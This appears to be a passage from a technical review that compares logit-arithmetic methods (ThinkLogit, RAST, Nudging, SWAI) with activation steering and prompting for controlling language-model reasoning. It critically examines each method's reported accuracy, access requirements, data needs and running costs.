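A guider may push the target away from correct solutions that the target would have reached alone. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues trained the guider further in a variant called ThinkLogit-DPO. DPO (direct preference optimization) makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in a pair and less likely to write the other. Le and colleagues used a loss of the same form to train their hint vector, but ThinkLogit-DPO uses it to update the guider's weights.

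They sampled five answers from each model to the harder problems in the MATH training set and built two types of preference pair. In one type, the target's correct short answer is preferred to the guider's wrong long one, which should teach the guider not to disturb good solutions. In the other, the guider's correct long answer is preferred to the target's wrong short one, which should make the guider more confident where the target needs help. The second type made up 78% of the 55,183 possible pairs. Training used 10,000 randomly drawn pairs and adjusted 78 million parameters.

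The average over all six tests rose only from 42.5% to 43.5%. Accuracy increased by 3.2 points on the level 5 problems, 2.5 on AIME 2025, 1.5 on AMC23 and 0.6 on GPQA, but fell by 0.4 on AIME 2024. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benefit doesn't carry over to code because all the pairs were about mathematics. This is plausible, but a drop of 1.7 points could also be noise. With the trained guider, the target still scored 4.1 points higher on code than it did alone.

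Both types of pair seem necessary. On AMC23, training the guider on both gave a score of 63.7%, compared with 57.2% for only the pairs in which the guider was right and 51.9% for only those in which the target was right. The untrained guider gave 62.2%, so training on one type was worse than no training. Training on pairs of right and wrong answers from the guider alone gave 58.8%.

### Guiding models with other vocabularies

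Two models' logits can be added only if each position refers to the same token in both models. This holds within the Qwen family but not between Qwen and Llama. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched the two vocabularies by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one spelling into another. Most common words should have an exact counterpart, and any other token is matched with the one spelled most similarly. Each pair of vocabularies needs to be matched only once.

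Matching tokens across two vocabularies by spelling can pair tokens with different meanings. If one vocabulary had a single token for "127" and the other needed three, no single token in the second would be a correct match. Such errors may matter little when the guider mainly promotes common words like "Wait", but could matter more when it corrects a calculation.

The researchers used the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation to guide three instruction-tuned models from other families: Llama-3.3-70B, OLMo-2-32B and EXAONE-3.5-32B. When decoding always selected the most likely token, accuracy on MATH-500 rose for all three, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, for EXAONE. Because these models were already trained to answer requests, better presentation of answers is a less likely explanation for the gains than it would be for a base model.

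Still, a gain of 25.9 points means EXAONE started at 74% or lower. The guider alone scored 78.6% on the same benchmark in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments. EXAONE could therefore have improved this much by following the guider, without adding much of its own knowledge.

### How the guided model fails

Zhang and colleagues describe three failures in which the guider steers the target towards more reasoning, but the target doesn't find a better approach. In one AIME problem about a family of line segments, the target sets up the right equations but doesn't identify the curve it needs, which touches all the segments. It then rederives the same condition in different words for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing.

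In a game where players remove one or four tokens from a stack, the target correctly works out that a stack of 21 is a winning position, but a few lines later it lists 21 among the losing ones. The error hides a pattern that repeats every five numbers, and the target returns to checking stacks one by one. It can't check all 2,024 within the length limit.

The third problem asks for a grid of six digits in which the columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The target assumes that the tens digits and the units digits each add up to 9, but the tens digits add up to 8 and the units digits to 19. When the assumption leads to 18 = 9, the target writes "Wait" and rereads the question several times, but never checks the assumption.

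In all three cases, the text contains the outward signs of long reasoning. The researchers suggest lowering $\alpha$ when the text starts to repeat itself, which might stop a loop but wouldn't supply the missing idea.

### RAST and the tokens that reinforcement learning changes

A small model can transfer the effects of reinforcement learning as well as long traces like those of DeepSeek-R1. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the same formula with guiders from SimpleRL-Zoo, a collection of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models. They expected the changes to transfer between model sizes because reinforcement learning seemed to alter only a few tokens.

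To test this, they took 50 solutions to MATH-500 problems by SimpleRL-32B, which always chose its most likely token. They fed each solution to the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, one token at a time, and checked whether the base model's own first choice $t'_{i+1}$ matched the next token $t_{i+1}$. The path coverage rate is the share of matches:

$$\text{PCR} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathbb{1}\big[t'_{i+1} = t_{i+1}\big]$$

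The two models in each pair agreed on 95.2% of tokens for the 32-billion-parameter pair, 95.6% for the 14-billion pair and 96.0% for the 7-billion pair. SimpleRL-32B writes about 660 tokens per MATH-500 problem, so the two 32-billion models would disagree on roughly 30 tokens per problem.

High coverage alone doesn't show that the disagreements matter, since much of a mathematical solution is easy to predict from the earlier steps. But the token replacements in *Sparse but Critical* showed that such rare differences can decide accuracy, and the paper also confirms that they are rare in this model. On AIME 2024, the next-token probabilities of SimpleRL-32B and its base model were almost identical at more than 98% of positions. For a version trained with DAPO, a less restrictive form of reinforcement learning, the figure was 83%. Supervised fine-tuning changed the same base model's probabilities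 at many more positions. ThinkLogit's main guider learned by supervised distillation, so it probably intervenes much more often than RAST's guiders.

When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the coverage test with RAST, the match with SimpleRL-32B's solutions rose only from 95.2% to 96.4%, so RAST removes about a quarter of the disagreements. Either the disagreements it removes are the most important ones, or the guided model reaches correct answers in somewhat different ways.

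### How much accuracy RAST recovers

The main experiments used six mathematics tests, with Qwen2.5-32B as the target model. The table gives unweighted averages over the tests. The last column averages the share of the gap that RAST closed on each test.

| Guider's size | Guider alone | Target with guider | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guider | – | 45.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | – | 49.3% | 27% |
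| 7 billion | 50.9% | 53.7% | 63% |
| 14 billion | 53.5% | 56.2% | 85% |
| Target trained by reinforcement learning | – | 58.8% | 100% |

The 27% reflects a correction to the paper, which reports a recovery of 84.1% for the smallest guider on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems. The recovery calculated from the scores printed beside that figure is 32.5%. Ouyang and colleagues partly attribute this guider's small gains to a prompt that didn't match its training.

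Larger guiders recover more of the gap between the untrained and trained target, but they are also better models. The 14-billion-parameter guider alone scores only 2.7 points below the combination of guider and target, and the 7-billion one only 2.8 points below. Switching to the guider alone could therefore close most of the gap, so a recovery of 85% doesn't mean that a weak guider has elicited reasoning from a much stronger target.

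The researchers scored the untrained targets from one greedy run but averaged 32 sampled runs at temperature 1 for everything else. Greedy decoding usually raises a base model's score, so on the larger tests this mismatch probably understates RAST's effect. For example, if sampling lowered Qwen2.5-32B's MATH-500 score from 68.6% to 58.6%, the recovery with the 7-billion-parameter guider would rise from 82% to 90%.

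The AIME 2024 scores, however, are very noisy because they come from a single greedy run on 30 problems. Qwen2.5-32B solved one problem (3.3%), whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 14.6% for the same model over eight samples. With their score as the baseline, the 14-billion-parameter guider would have recovered 28% of the gap on AIME instead of 62%. The two studies used different sampling settings and probably different prompts, so neither number is exact.

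RAST has no warm-up, so it can also improve how answers begin. *Sparse but Critical* found that reinforcement learning changed SimpleRL-32B most near the start of an answer, and slightly more at the end than in the middle. So part of what RAST transfers may be a better opening and a proper ending.

RAST doesn't produce long chains of thought. With the 14-billion-parameter guider, the target wrote 592 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with 567 without guidance. On AIME 2024, its answers shortened from 1,447 to 1,165 tokens, close to SimpleRL-32B's average of 1,184. RAST is evidence that a small model's logits can transfer accuracy, but not that they can elicit deliberation on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's.

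The gains were smaller outside the Qwen family, except on GSM8K. An 8-billion-parameter guider raised Llama-3.1-70B from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH-500, from 0% to 2.8% on AIME 2024, from 5.9% to 7.1% on OlympiadBench and from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the larger gains come from the guider's training on similar problems. The share of the gap that the guider closed is unknown because there was no 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same reinforcement learning to compare against.

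A test on code gives a cleaner comparison because both scores come from greedy decoding. The average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three benchmarks rose from 62.1% to 66.5% with a 7-billion-parameter guider trained on programming.

### Supplying whole words where the target is uncertain

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) replaces arithmetic on logits with a simpler rule. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small instruction-tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues from there. Because the models exchange words, they don't need the same vocabulary.

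The rule works because a base model tends to be uncertain in the places where instruction tuning would change its choice. A threshold of 0.5 would catch more than 80% of these places while selecting only 11% of all tokens. The table shows results on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt.

| Base model | Nudging model | Base alone | Nudging model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.0% | 25.5% | 46.2% |
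| Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-2B-it | 6.7% | 63.8% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 6.7% | 25.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | OLMo-7B-it | 6.7% | 14.1% | 43.3% |

Most of the supplied words are openings, list numbers and transitions, such as "Sure" or "So, let's". Such words from a model that scores 14.1% can't have given Gemma much arithmetic skill, so Gemma must already have had it. Gemma's 6.7% score mainly reflects how it responds to a bare question. The baselines of ThinkLogit and RAST may understate their target models' reasoning ability in the same way.

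On 200 questions from each of 11 datasets, Nudging also beat proxy-tuning by 4.8 to 9.7 points on average, depending on the model family. It was about 19 times as fast in a simple implementation, and with caching it took about 15% longer than the base model alone.

Fei and colleagues found that using a larger nudging model helped little, while using a larger base model helped a lot. ThinkLogit and RAST, however, improved much more with larger guiding models. Apparently a small model can start an answer well, but choosing when to reconsider or which approach to try requires a more capable model. The tests also differ in difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive.

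Fei and colleagues left backtracking to future work. Uncertainty may be a poor cue for when to backtrack, because a model that has overlooked its own mistake may be quite confident about the next word. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared ways of choosing where a model trained by reinforcement learning should replace the base model's tokens. Replacing tokens that training had made much less likely matched the trained model's accuracy after changing about 10% of tokens, while replacing tokens where the base model was uncertain took clearly more replacements. But the more efficient method requires the trained version of the same model, which Nudging is meant to make unnecessary.

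The same work also pushes the trained model's probabilities at selected tokens further in the direction training had moved them, which improves accuracy without more training. This is logit arithmetic with the model's own earlier version as the anti-expert, so it can help only after the model has been trained.

Two other papers compare combined models with repeated attempts by a single model. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) includes a small proxy-tuning test in which a fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model guides Qwen3-1.7B on difficult problems. With one attempt each, the guided model did better than an ordinary retry on CruxEval, which asks what a program does, but worse on GPQA. *ThinkFuse* (2026) combines the reasoning paths of small models instead of adding their logits token by token, and its baselines include a majority vote over three or five answers from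 Qwen3-4B. The same comparison would be useful for ThinkLogit and RAST, with the guider answering several times on its own.

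## Direct comparisons of accuracy, access, data and cost

Published tests that compare activation steering and logit control on the same model and task are hard to find. Most of them evaluate ways to shorten or redirect the reasoning of a model that already reasons at length, and none compares logit arithmetic with steering on an ordinary model. Researchers sometimes decline to make the comparison. For example, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds a steering direction at randomly chosen tokens and treats a rival method that acts on the logits as not directly comparable. The rival method trains an extra model to choose where to intervene, generates several answers, and uses a reward model to pick one.

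EELo-CoT and ThinkLogit at least share a target model, Qwen2.5-32B, and two benchmarks.

| Test | EELo-CoT | ThinkLogit |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 45.0% → 62.5% | 57.2% → 62.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.4% → 40.4% | 36.9% → 41.8% |

The final scores are close. EELo-CoT gains far more on AMC23 only because the same unmodified model starts 12 points lower in that study. Differences in prompts and sampling probably explain part of that 12-point difference. The table is therefore no evidence that either family is better, and comparing gains is not very informative when the baselines differ this much.

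### A steering vector against a penalty on words

The most useful head-to-head test is in the work that introduced SEAL, the method that Zhuang and colleagues later tried to improve. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, split reasoning traces at blank lines and sort the paragraphs by keyword. Paragraphs with phrases like "wait" or "make sure" count as reflection, those with phrases like "another approach" count as transition, and all others count as execution. By default the traces are the model's own, on 1,000 problems from the MATH training set. SEAL averages the hidden states at the paragraph breaks for execution ($E$) and for the other two types together ($RT$), and subtracts:

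$$S = \bar{H}_E - \bar{H}_{RT}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha S$$

During generation, SEAL adds $S$ in one layer at every paragraph break, with $\alpha = 1$. This makes the model more likely to continue its solution and less likely to check it or start again.

The logit baseline subtracts a fixed amount from the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Chen and colleagues tried four amounts and found that subtracting 3 usually worked best. This divides a word's odds by about 20, so a 50% probability of "wait" falls to about 5%. The table shows accuracy without intervention, with this penalty on both reflection and transition words, and with SEAL. The sampled scores are averages over three runs.

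| Test | Model | Greedy: none / penalty / SEAL | Sampled: none / penalty / SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0 / 76.6 / 78.0 | 79.9 / 80.3 / 81.6 |
| MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8 / 87.4 / 89.4 | 89.7 / 90.3 / 91.3 |
| MATH-500 | QwQ-32B* | 90.4 / 89.4 / 91.0 | 91.1 / 92.1 / 92.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5 / 25.8 / 28.5 | 29.6 / 28.2 / 32.2 |
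| LiveCodeBench | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.5 / 46.3 / 51.7 | 49.7 / 53.8 / 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | QwQ-32B* | 62.5 / 63.0 / 63.5 | 76.2 / 81.5 / 82.8 |

*The greedy runs used the earlier preview version of this model.

SEAL beats this penalty in every comparison in the table, though not on GSM8K, where the penalty scored 88.6% and SEAL 88.4% with the 7-billion-parameter model. The headline gain of 11 points on MATH-500 is misleading because it comes from greedy decoding with the smallest model. Switching that model to sampling adds 12.9 points, more than SEAL does. Greedy decoding tends to make these distilled models repeat themselves endlessly, so any method that interrupts the loops will appear effective. With sampling, SEAL adds 1.4 to 1.7 points on MATH-500.

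With sampling, SEAL's average gain over the six rows is 3.4 points and the penalty's is 1.7, so a crude change to a few logits gives about half the gain of steering. The two methods shorten outputs on MATH-500 by similar amounts, 13% to 26% for SEAL and 14% to 20% for the penalty. SEAL's accuracy advantage over the penalty on MATH-500 is at most 1.3 points, or six or seven problems. On LiveCodeBench, it is larger for the two distilled models, at 4.0 and 2.5 points (16 and 10 of 400 problems).

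Chen and colleagues explain the difference by counting rephrased reflections. Under the penalty, the model wrote more paragraphs that used different words to check or change its approach, while SEAL reduced the number of these paragraphs too. SEAL's vector doesn't depend much on paragraphs that open with "Wait" or "Alternatively". When they selected paragraphs only by phrases that can appear anywhere in them, SEAL still raised the smallest model's greedy score on MATH-500 to 75.6%, compared with 78.0% for the full set of rules.

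This is good evidence that steering does more than lower the probability of a short list of words, but not that it does more than any logit bias could. A fairer comparison would use a logit bias that adjusts the whole vocabulary, as the last-layer features of Fang and colleagues effectively do. Those features also outperform a method that changes only a few keywords. Fang and colleagues chose them by the tokens each one favours, which identified useful features with 28% higher precision than choosing by how strongly features respond to keywords.

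SEAL acts only at paragraph breaks, whereas the penalty applies throughout. In Vitenko's tests, banning words of doubt only at paragraph breaks reduced accuracy less than banning them everywhere. Part of SEAL's advantage over the penalty may therefore come from its timing.

### Changing when the reasoning ends

A reasoning model writes a special token when it stops reasoning and starts its final answer, so the simplest way to control the length of its reasoning through the logits is to change that token's score. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this method with activation steering in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*.

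Their vector is computed from questions alone, without reasoning traces. They averaged the hidden states just before the reasoning starts for each difficulty level of MATH problems, then subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the others. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction (cosines around 0.99), and their lengths grew with difficulty. A linear function of the hidden state at the same position predicted how many tokens the model would write, with a correlation above 0.8. Adding the average of the four vectors at every layer and token usually made the reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter.

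The vector lowers the logit of the end-of-reasoning token much more than the logits of random tokens. To test whether this explains the whole effect, Sheng and colleagues left the hidden states unchanged and multiplied only the end-of-reasoning token's logit by 2 or by 0.8. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over eight answers per problem.

| Model | No intervention | Steering towards longer reasoning | End-token logit doubled |
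|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.8% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.2% | 92.7% | 56.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.7% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.1% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 95.9% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

Doubling the logit did slightly better than steering in two models but ruined performance in a third. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013 while the answer after it grew from 386 to 5,795, so the model seems to have kept reasoning after the marker meant to end it. Multiplying the logit by 0.8 reduced accuracy to almost zero in all five models. In three of them, the reasoning ran nearly to the limit of 16,384 tokens, presumably because the models could no longer stop.

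Sheng and colleagues conclude that the change in the end token's logit results from the model's planning rather than causing it. Their test, which multiplies the logit by a factor, is too crude to show this. Suppose the logit is 20 when the model would normally stop. A factor of 0.8 subtracts 4, which divides the token's odds by 55, and a factor of 2 adds 20, which makes stopping almost certain. Smaller changes between these two might work well. Multiplying a logit is also arbitrary, because adding a constant to all logits leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but alters the effect of the multiplication. Adding a small bias to the logit would be a cleaner test.

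They also cite higher logits for words such as "Wait" as evidence that steering isn't superficial. But the reported increase for "Wait" is less than one ten-millionth, too small to noticeably change what the model writes.

The steering gains are small on MATH-500. They reach 5.8 points on AIME 2024 with the 14-billion-parameter model, or 14 of 240 answers, but the researchers seem to have picked the best of several steering strengths using the same tests. Better logit methods for controlling length already exist. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one, Budget Guidance, which trains a small predictor of how much reasoning remains and uses it at each step. Comparing a length vector with that method would be more informative.

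### Tasks with a single label as the answer

Activation steering and logit control are hardest to tell apart when the answer is one of two labels. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* starts from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that answered "entailment" to every contradiction question. When a vector was added at layer 13 of 16 on only those questions, the model got them all right. But on 500 entailment questions, the same vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

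On three other reasoning tests with 100 questions each, the vector and a fixed bias on the label logits gave identical accuracy in both Llama and Qwen. Agreement was likely because the researchers had matched the size of the bias to the vector's effect on the logits. A more informative test varied when the vector was added. The model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a label. Adding the vector only at the label produced the full improvement, while adding it only during the reasoning produced none, so the improvement did not depend on changes to the written reasoning.

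*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests whether steering promotes an answer's meaning or its place in the list of options by keeping the vector fixed and rearranging the answers. If "true" was option A when the researchers computed the vector and is now option B, steering could promote either "true" or "A". Steering at late layers often promoted the old position, which is A in this example. The result varied by model and task, and on a set of questions about social norms, steering promoted the meaning instead.

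These tests are a reason for caution with multiple-choice benchmarks such as GPQA, where a preference for one option can look like better reasoning. They matter less for competition mathematics, because a fixed vector can't favour the correct number on hundreds of different problems.

### What ThinkLogit's authors compared it with

Zhang and colleagues argue that activation steering and neuron amplification typically need white-box access and domain-specific supervision, and that training-free methods often lengthen the output without producing complex reasoning. They mention GLoRE and EELo-CoT when making this argument. But they tested no activation method in their main experiments or appendices, so the paper provides no evidence that ThinkLogit is more accurate than such methods.

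Zhang and colleagues compared ThinkLogit with budget forcing and with a prompt containing one long worked example. ThinkLogit was generally more accurate than both. Lengthening the answers further with budget forcing brought no further gain, since the model often repeated its conclusion in a loop. This agrees with the EELo-CoT ablation, in which inserting "wait" without amplification reduced the number of problems solved. Zhang and colleagues had to use the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for budget forcing because the base model produced poor text, so the two methods started from different models. The worked example lengthened the answers but lowered accuracy, as long examples also did in the GLoRE experiments.

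Suppressing "wait" is meant to shorten reasoning, so it suits models that already reason at length. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) introduced NOWAIT, which bans a list of words built from the 15 most frequent candidates in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. A user needs no labelled examples, only a way to ban tokens. NOWAIT can't elicit reasoning from a base model that seldom writes these words, so it isn't an alternative to ThinkLogit.

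### How much access logit arithmetic needs

Steering requires white-box access, as Zhang and colleagues say. Logit arithmetic requires less, since a provider could in principle add the guider's correction to the target's logits without revealing them. However, the provider would have to accept a new correction for every token in the vocabulary at every step. For Qwen2.5-32B, that is 152,064 numbers per generated token, or about 1.8 gigabytes for a 6,000-token answer at two bytes per number. Sending only the largest corrections would avoid most of this data transfer but reduce accuracy by an unknown amount.

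Zhang and colleagues give OpenAI's logit_bias setting as their commercial example. That setting can't do logit arithmetic if the bias stays the same throughout an answer, because the correction for "Wait" has to be large after a mistake and small elsewhere. A user could send a separate request for each token, but only if the interface accepts a new bias each time and lets the model continue a partly written answer. The GPT-3.5 interface in the proxy-tuning experiments didn't allow the model to continue a partly written answer. The method also fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the guider needs every token written so far as input.

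ThinkLogit's experiments don't test the access advantage, because all their target models have publicly downloadable weights. Anyone who runs such a model can also change its hidden states, and the strongest open models are now only some months behind the best closed ones. For most people with enough hardware, white-box access is therefore a smaller obstacle than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Logit access would still help in the other case they describe, in which a small model on a user's device guides a central model without exposing the small model's private training data.

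### Data and supervision

The table compares what a user must have before applying each method to a new target model.

| Method | Data or models needed | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | The model's own traces, which keywords sort automatically | White-box |
| Length vector | Questions sorted by difficulty | White-box |
| GLoRE | Long traces in mathematics and ordinary traces in each subject | White-box |
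| EELo-CoT | 160 pairs of good and bad answers | White-box, and control of the text |
| Trained vectors | Problems, with or without known answers | White-box, including gradients |
| ThinkLogit, RAST | A small reasoning model and its version before reasoning training | Logits at every step |
| SWAI | Text that people have labelled by style | Logits at every step |
| NOWAIT | A list of words | A way to ban tokens |
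| Budget forcing | None | A way to continue the answer |
| Prompting | None | Text only |

The criticism that steering needs domain-specific supervision applies to GLoRE, which uses traces from each subject, but not to SEAL. SEAL's vector from mathematics improved programming accuracy without any programming examples, and it outperformed a vector built from programming traces. With greedy decoding, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.7% on LiveCodeBench with the mathematics vector and 49.0% with the programming vector. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 28.5% and 23.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the mathematics vector did better because MATH is more varied. By contrast, ThinkLogit-DPO, which trained its guider on mathematics, was less accurate on code than plain ThinkLogit.

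ThinkLogit requires no new data if a suitable small model exists, but its main guider had already been trained on about 800,000 examples. A user who wants a behaviour that no released model has would need to train a guider, whereas a contrastive direction might need only a few hundred traces.

It is also possible to derive a logit correction from text alone, with no guider. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, do this with SWAI, which compares how often each token occurs in text with a desired property and in other text. If $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the two frequencies of a token $v$, slightly smoothed to handle rare tokens, its score is

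$$s(v) = \log\frac{p^{+}(v)}{1-p^{+}(v)} - \log\frac{p^{-}(v)}{1-p^{-}(v)}$$

SWAI divides this by its standard error so that a few chance occurrences don't produce a high score. At each step, it takes the tokens to which the model already assigns the highest probabilities and adds the same bias to those with the highest scores. Limiting the choice to probable tokens keeps the text fluent.

When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote text for a given reading level, GPT-4o judged that the output matched that level 84.5% of the time with SWAI, 37.1% with a prompt and 35.1% with DExperts. For politeness, the scores were 77.2%, 56.7% and 68.8%. The prompt is a weak baseline here because the model was a base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions.

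An and colleagues tested SWAI on reading level, politeness and toxicity, but not on reasoning. One could build a score table from long and short reasoning traces, and "Wait" would probably rank high in it. But SWAI would boost "Wait" wherever it was among the likely tokens, whether or not the model had just made a mistake. It would never boost "Wait" where the model gave it a low probability, which is where a boost would help a base model most. SWAI is therefore much less promising for long reasoning than for style.

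### Running costs

Adding one vector to a hidden state of Qwen2.5-32B takes 5,120 additions, which is negligible next to the tens of billions of operations the model performs for each token. Chen and colleagues timed SEAL on 50 problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAL slightly increased the speed, from 41.4 to 43.5 tokens per second, because shorter texts leave less in the key-value cache to process. The average time per answer fell from 113 to 70 seconds.

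ThinkLogit runs two extra models at every step. If each has 1.5 billion parameters, they add about 9% to the total parameter count, and all three models still fit on the same two 46-gigabyte GPUs. But the speed fell by a quarter, from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, because the software ran the models one after another. Zhang and colleagues expect the difference to nearly disappear if the models run in parallel, though they haven't measured this. The fine-tuned R1 distillation, which is the same size as the target, was also slower than the target, at 9.1 tokens per second, perhaps because it also writes long answers. ThinkLogit was 16% slower than that model.

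Longer answers add much more to ThinkLogit's generation time than the extra models do. Its answers on AIME 2025 were more than five times as long as the target's, so at the measured speeds each would take about 13 minutes instead of just under 2. A steering vector that produced equally long reasoning would save only the time added by the guider and its base version.

Zhang and colleagues report that on AIME 2025, four attempts with ThinkLogit were more likely to include a correct answer than 16 attempts by the target alone, and they call this a fourfold gain in sample efficiency. But four guided answers contain about 24,000 tokens and 16 ordinary ones about 18,000, so ThinkLogit generates more text. With 16 attempts each, the version with the DPO-trained guider was about 17 points ahead of the target, but a comparison at equal compute would allow the target at least 80 attempts. The guider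 alone also did almost as well as ThinkLogit on this test, with a small fraction of the compute.

Building a steering vector also takes compute, but only once. For the stability filter of Zhuang and colleagues, the model generates ten continuations of up to 128 tokens for each of 541 paragraphs. That is at most 692,000 tokens, roughly what the same model generates for 150 MATH-500 problems. Trained vectors take more compute, at least about five GPU-hours per experiment in the work of Vakada and colleagues.

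### Prompting as a rival

Steering and logit control both need to offer some advantage over changing the prompt, which takes almost no extra resources and needs only text access. RealControlBench compares prompting with several kinds of steering vector, but not with any logit method. Cai and colleagues used 280 MATH-500 problems to test accuracy and all 500 to test whether the models could reason more briefly. The steering rows in the table show the best steering method for each measure, which favours steering because the method was chosen using the test results.

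| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without intervention | 228 | 136 | 141 |
| Solved with a prompt | 222 | 146 | 134 |
| Solved with the best steering | 236 | 145 | 143 |
| Prompt for brevity: length / accuracy | −41.5% / −3.6 points | −29.6% / −3.4 points | −38.4% / −4.6 points |
| Most concise steering: length / accuracy | −3.2% / +1.2 points | −22.8% / −16.8 points | −2.3% / 0 points |

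Steering solved 14 and 9 more problems than the prompt in two models and one fewer in the third. The prompt was clearly better at shortening the reasoning, since the steering vectors either shortened it very little or, in Llama, caused a large loss of accuracy. ASC, by contrast, cut some models' answers by more than half with no apparent loss of accuracy. This difference suggests that results depend heavily on the model and on how carefully the researchers tuned the method.

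Prompting is less effective at controlling reflection. In experiments by Zhuang and colleagues, asking the model to reflect less brought little more than a third of the filtered vector's gain. They also turned the prompt into a vector by subtracting the hidden states for the question alone from those for the question with the instruction. With this vector, the model solved only one more problem than with no intervention, a smaller gain than the prompt itself produced.

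*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests steering on syllogisms, where a believable conclusion can mislead a model about whether an argument is valid. It reports that step-by-step prompting scored 12% to 64% lower than steering in relative terms, while fine-tuning mostly scored within about 7% of steering, above or below. The steering method trains small modules for this one task, while the prompt is general, so its advantage over prompting partly reflects the extra training.

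The failure of the prompt vector may have a simple cause. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model answer with and without an instruction in the prompt, and measured how much the instruction changed the hidden state at each token of the same answer. The change was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. A fixed vector, which has the same strength everywhere, can't reproduce this. They therefore trained a vector $z$ together with a rule that sets its strength from the current hidden state:

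$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

Where $w \cdot h + b$ is negative, the hidden state doesn't change. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ to imitate the effect of the prompt, either by matching the hidden states or by making the prompted answer more likely. Researchers can leave answers in which the prompt failed out of the training, so the trained steering could in principle work better than the prompt.

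This method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. It also compared well with prompting on two of them, AxBench (which tests whether a model brings a given concept into its text) and a test of personas. Neither involves long reasoning. If the method also works for long reasoning, it would give steering one benefit that logit arithmetic gets from its guider, a correction that depends on what the model has just written, without running two extra models.
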